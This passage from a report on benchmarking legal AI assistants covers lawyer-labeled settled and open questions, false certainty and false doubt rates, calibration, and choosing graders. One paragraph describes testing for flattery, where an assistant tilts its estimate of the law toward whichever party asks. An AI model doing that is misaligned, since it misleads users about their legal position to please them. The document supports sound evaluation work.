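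Evaluators can also score pairs strictly, giving credit only when the assistant labels both versions correctly. An assistant that always hedges would score zero, as would one that always sounds certain.

To label the test questions, five lawyers from the relevant jurisdiction should research each one separately. Each would record an answer and say whether competent colleagues would agree with it. The answers alone would not be enough, because all five lawyers may lean the same way on a question they consider open. Each would also list the main authorities on both sides. The lawyers would then see one another's lists and could change their labels, since some disagreements only mean that somebody missed a case.

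The developer should keep the labels from both rounds. The 200 questions would be ones on which at least four of the five lawyers agree, after the second round, whether the law is settled. Questions that divide the lawyers three to two would form a separate group, because either label is defensible. Most existing benchmarks don't preserve this kind of disagreement. Chen and colleagues, for instance, had several experts draft rubrics for each question and then merged the rubrics into one.

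This would be expensive. Each question in Legal Research Bench took about four hours of attorneys' time. If five lawyers each spent another hour labeling each question, 200 questions would take 1,800 hours and cost $225,000 at $125 an hour. A pilot with 20 pairs would cost much less and could show whether the lawyers' labels are consistent enough to use.

Every question needs a date, as in Legal Research Bench, where prompts tell the model to answer as of a given day. That instruction may not be enough if the assistant can search the live web, because it could find the 2020 ruling while answering a question set in 2019. For older questions, dated research files like those suggested for training would prevent this. Current questions can use live search, but lawyers would have to recheck the labels before each new round of testing.

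A developer can test for flattery by asking the assistant the same question from each party's side. Suppose a landlord and a tenant describe the same lease and ask whether a clause is enforceable. If the assistant tells the landlord there is a 70% chance and the tenant 45%, its estimate has shifted by 25 points in favor of whoever is asking. It can give them different advice on what to do next, but it should describe the law the same way to both. Asking again without identifying the asker would show which of the two answers had shifted.

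### Working out the scores

Imagine that an assistant gives these results:

| Lawyers' label | Assistant says settled | Assistant says open | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | 102 | 18 | 120 |
| Open | 30 | 50 | 80 |

Its false certainty rate is 30 ÷ 80 = 37.5%, and its false doubt rate is 18 ÷ 120 = 15%. Its overall accuracy is 76%, but you can't tell from that figure which mistake is more common. An assistant that called every question settled would have 60% accuracy and a 100% false certainty rate.

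With so few questions, the rates are approximate. The 95% margins of error are about 11 points either way for false certainty and 6 for false doubt. A new version of the assistant that scored 33% on false certainty might be no better than the old one.

Suppose a more cautious version calls only 15 open questions settled but calls 42 settled ones open. It makes 57 mistakes, compared with the original's 48. But if false certainty is five times as harmful as false doubt, its weighted total is 117, compared with 168 for the original. The cautious version is better whenever false certainty is more than 1.6 times as harmful as false doubt.

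The rates also mean different things for different users. This table applies the original version's error rates to two imaginary groups.

| User | Questions that are really open | When the assistant says "settled", it is wrong | When it says "open", it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper | 5% | 2% of the time | 82% of the time |
| Lawyer preparing appeals | 60% | 40% of the time | 14% of the time |

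Most of the warnings the shopkeeper gets would be false alarms, and he might soon learn to ignore them. The appeal lawyer, however, could not safely rely on the assistant when it calls a question settled. A developer should therefore estimate how many of its users' questions are unsettled before deciding which error to reduce first.

The test should also record whether the assistant gives the right reason why a question is open. If the test has 80 open questions and the assistant recognises 50 of them but gives the right reason for only 36, it has fully identified 45% of the 80.

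Coverage of contrary authority can be scored as in the proposed training reward, by finding the share of each side's main authorities that the assistant accurately describes and taking the lower share. Suppose the lawyers listed four main authorities for the tenant and three for the landlord. If the assistant accurately describes three of the tenant's and one of the landlord's, its coverage is one in three. The average should include open questions that the assistant called settled. Otherwise, the assistant could improve its score by failing to recognize that the hardest questions are open.

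To test calibration, the developer can ask the assistant how likely it is that the law on each question is settled and compare its answers with the lawyers' labels. If the assistant says 90% for 50 questions and the lawyers label 38 of them (76%) settled, it is overconfident by 14 percentage points. Forecasts of what a court will decide need a separate check against later rulings, which may take years. The Brier score can summarise the accuracy of either kind of probability.

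To measure stability, the developer can put each question in five different wordings and count how often the label changes, though a label that stays the same can still be wrong. Drozdov and colleagues ran each model only once per question, so their results don't show how often the labels would change.

### Who grades the answers?

Lawyers disagree about grading as well as about law. Drozdov and colleagues had three attorneys mark 341 rubric items and report that the attorneys agreed with the majority on 83.4% of them, but a table in their paper labels this figure as agreement between pairs of attorneys. The three split two to one on about half the items if the figure measures agreement with the majority, and on about a quarter if it measures agreement between pairs. Both rates are high, given that attorneys had chosen the questions because the answers were objective.

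GPT-5.4, the model that graded the benchmark, matched the attorneys' majority on 87.4% of the items. If the attorneys' 83.4% agreement rate is for pairs of attorneys, each attorney would have matched the majority about 92% of the time, which is more often than the model did. The model is probably still good enough to grade a large test if lawyers check a sample of its grades, especially for answers that hedge.

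A more basic choice is whether graders should use a rubric at all. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared rubrics with asking graders which of two answers is better. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. Better answers were meant to be more precise and complete, take clearer positions, and handle competing interpretations with more care. Fifty-one lawyers then judged the answers, using a rubric for some tasks and comparing pairs for others.

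| | Rubric | Comparing two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the intended ranking (1 is perfect) | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Higher-quality answer came out ahead | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per judgment | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

These results favour comparisons, but the better answers were also longer. When Yang and colleagues reversed which answer was longer in 300 further comparisons, they estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' preference for the better answers was associated with length. If all of that association were bias, the 66.9% would fall to roughly 56%, hardly better than the rubric. Some of the preference for longer answers may be legitimate, because a careful legal answer often needs more words. The lawyers also agreed with the majority of their colleagues on only 66.2% of comparisons.

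Comparisons can also lead graders to prefer the worse answer on unsettled questions. For example, a lawyer who doesn't know about the Tax Court's decisions might prefer the confident, one-sided answer to the 1975 gift tax question. Graders should therefore see the list of authorities before comparing answers.

Graders can use a rubric with a few narrow criteria to check whether an answer called the question settled and whether it described the contrary cases accurately, which shows them what went wrong. Lawyers can then compare answers of similar length and choose the one that would help the client more. This comparison can reveal when an answer meets every criterion but is hard to use.

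Using several models as graders may be safer than using one. *LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) graded law exam answers with three models and kept the lowest score, partly because a model may favour answers from its own family. Taking the lowest score is sensible when the professor's answer is the standard. On an open question, it would let one harsh grader reject a view that many lawyers would accept, so it would be better to send disagreements between graders to a lawyer.

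Expert graders may also overlook wording that ordinary users misunderstand. A developer could show some answers to people without legal training and ask them whether the law is settled and what they would do next. If most readers of the gift tax answer still thought no tax could be due, the developer would need to change the wording, even if every lawyer had approved it.
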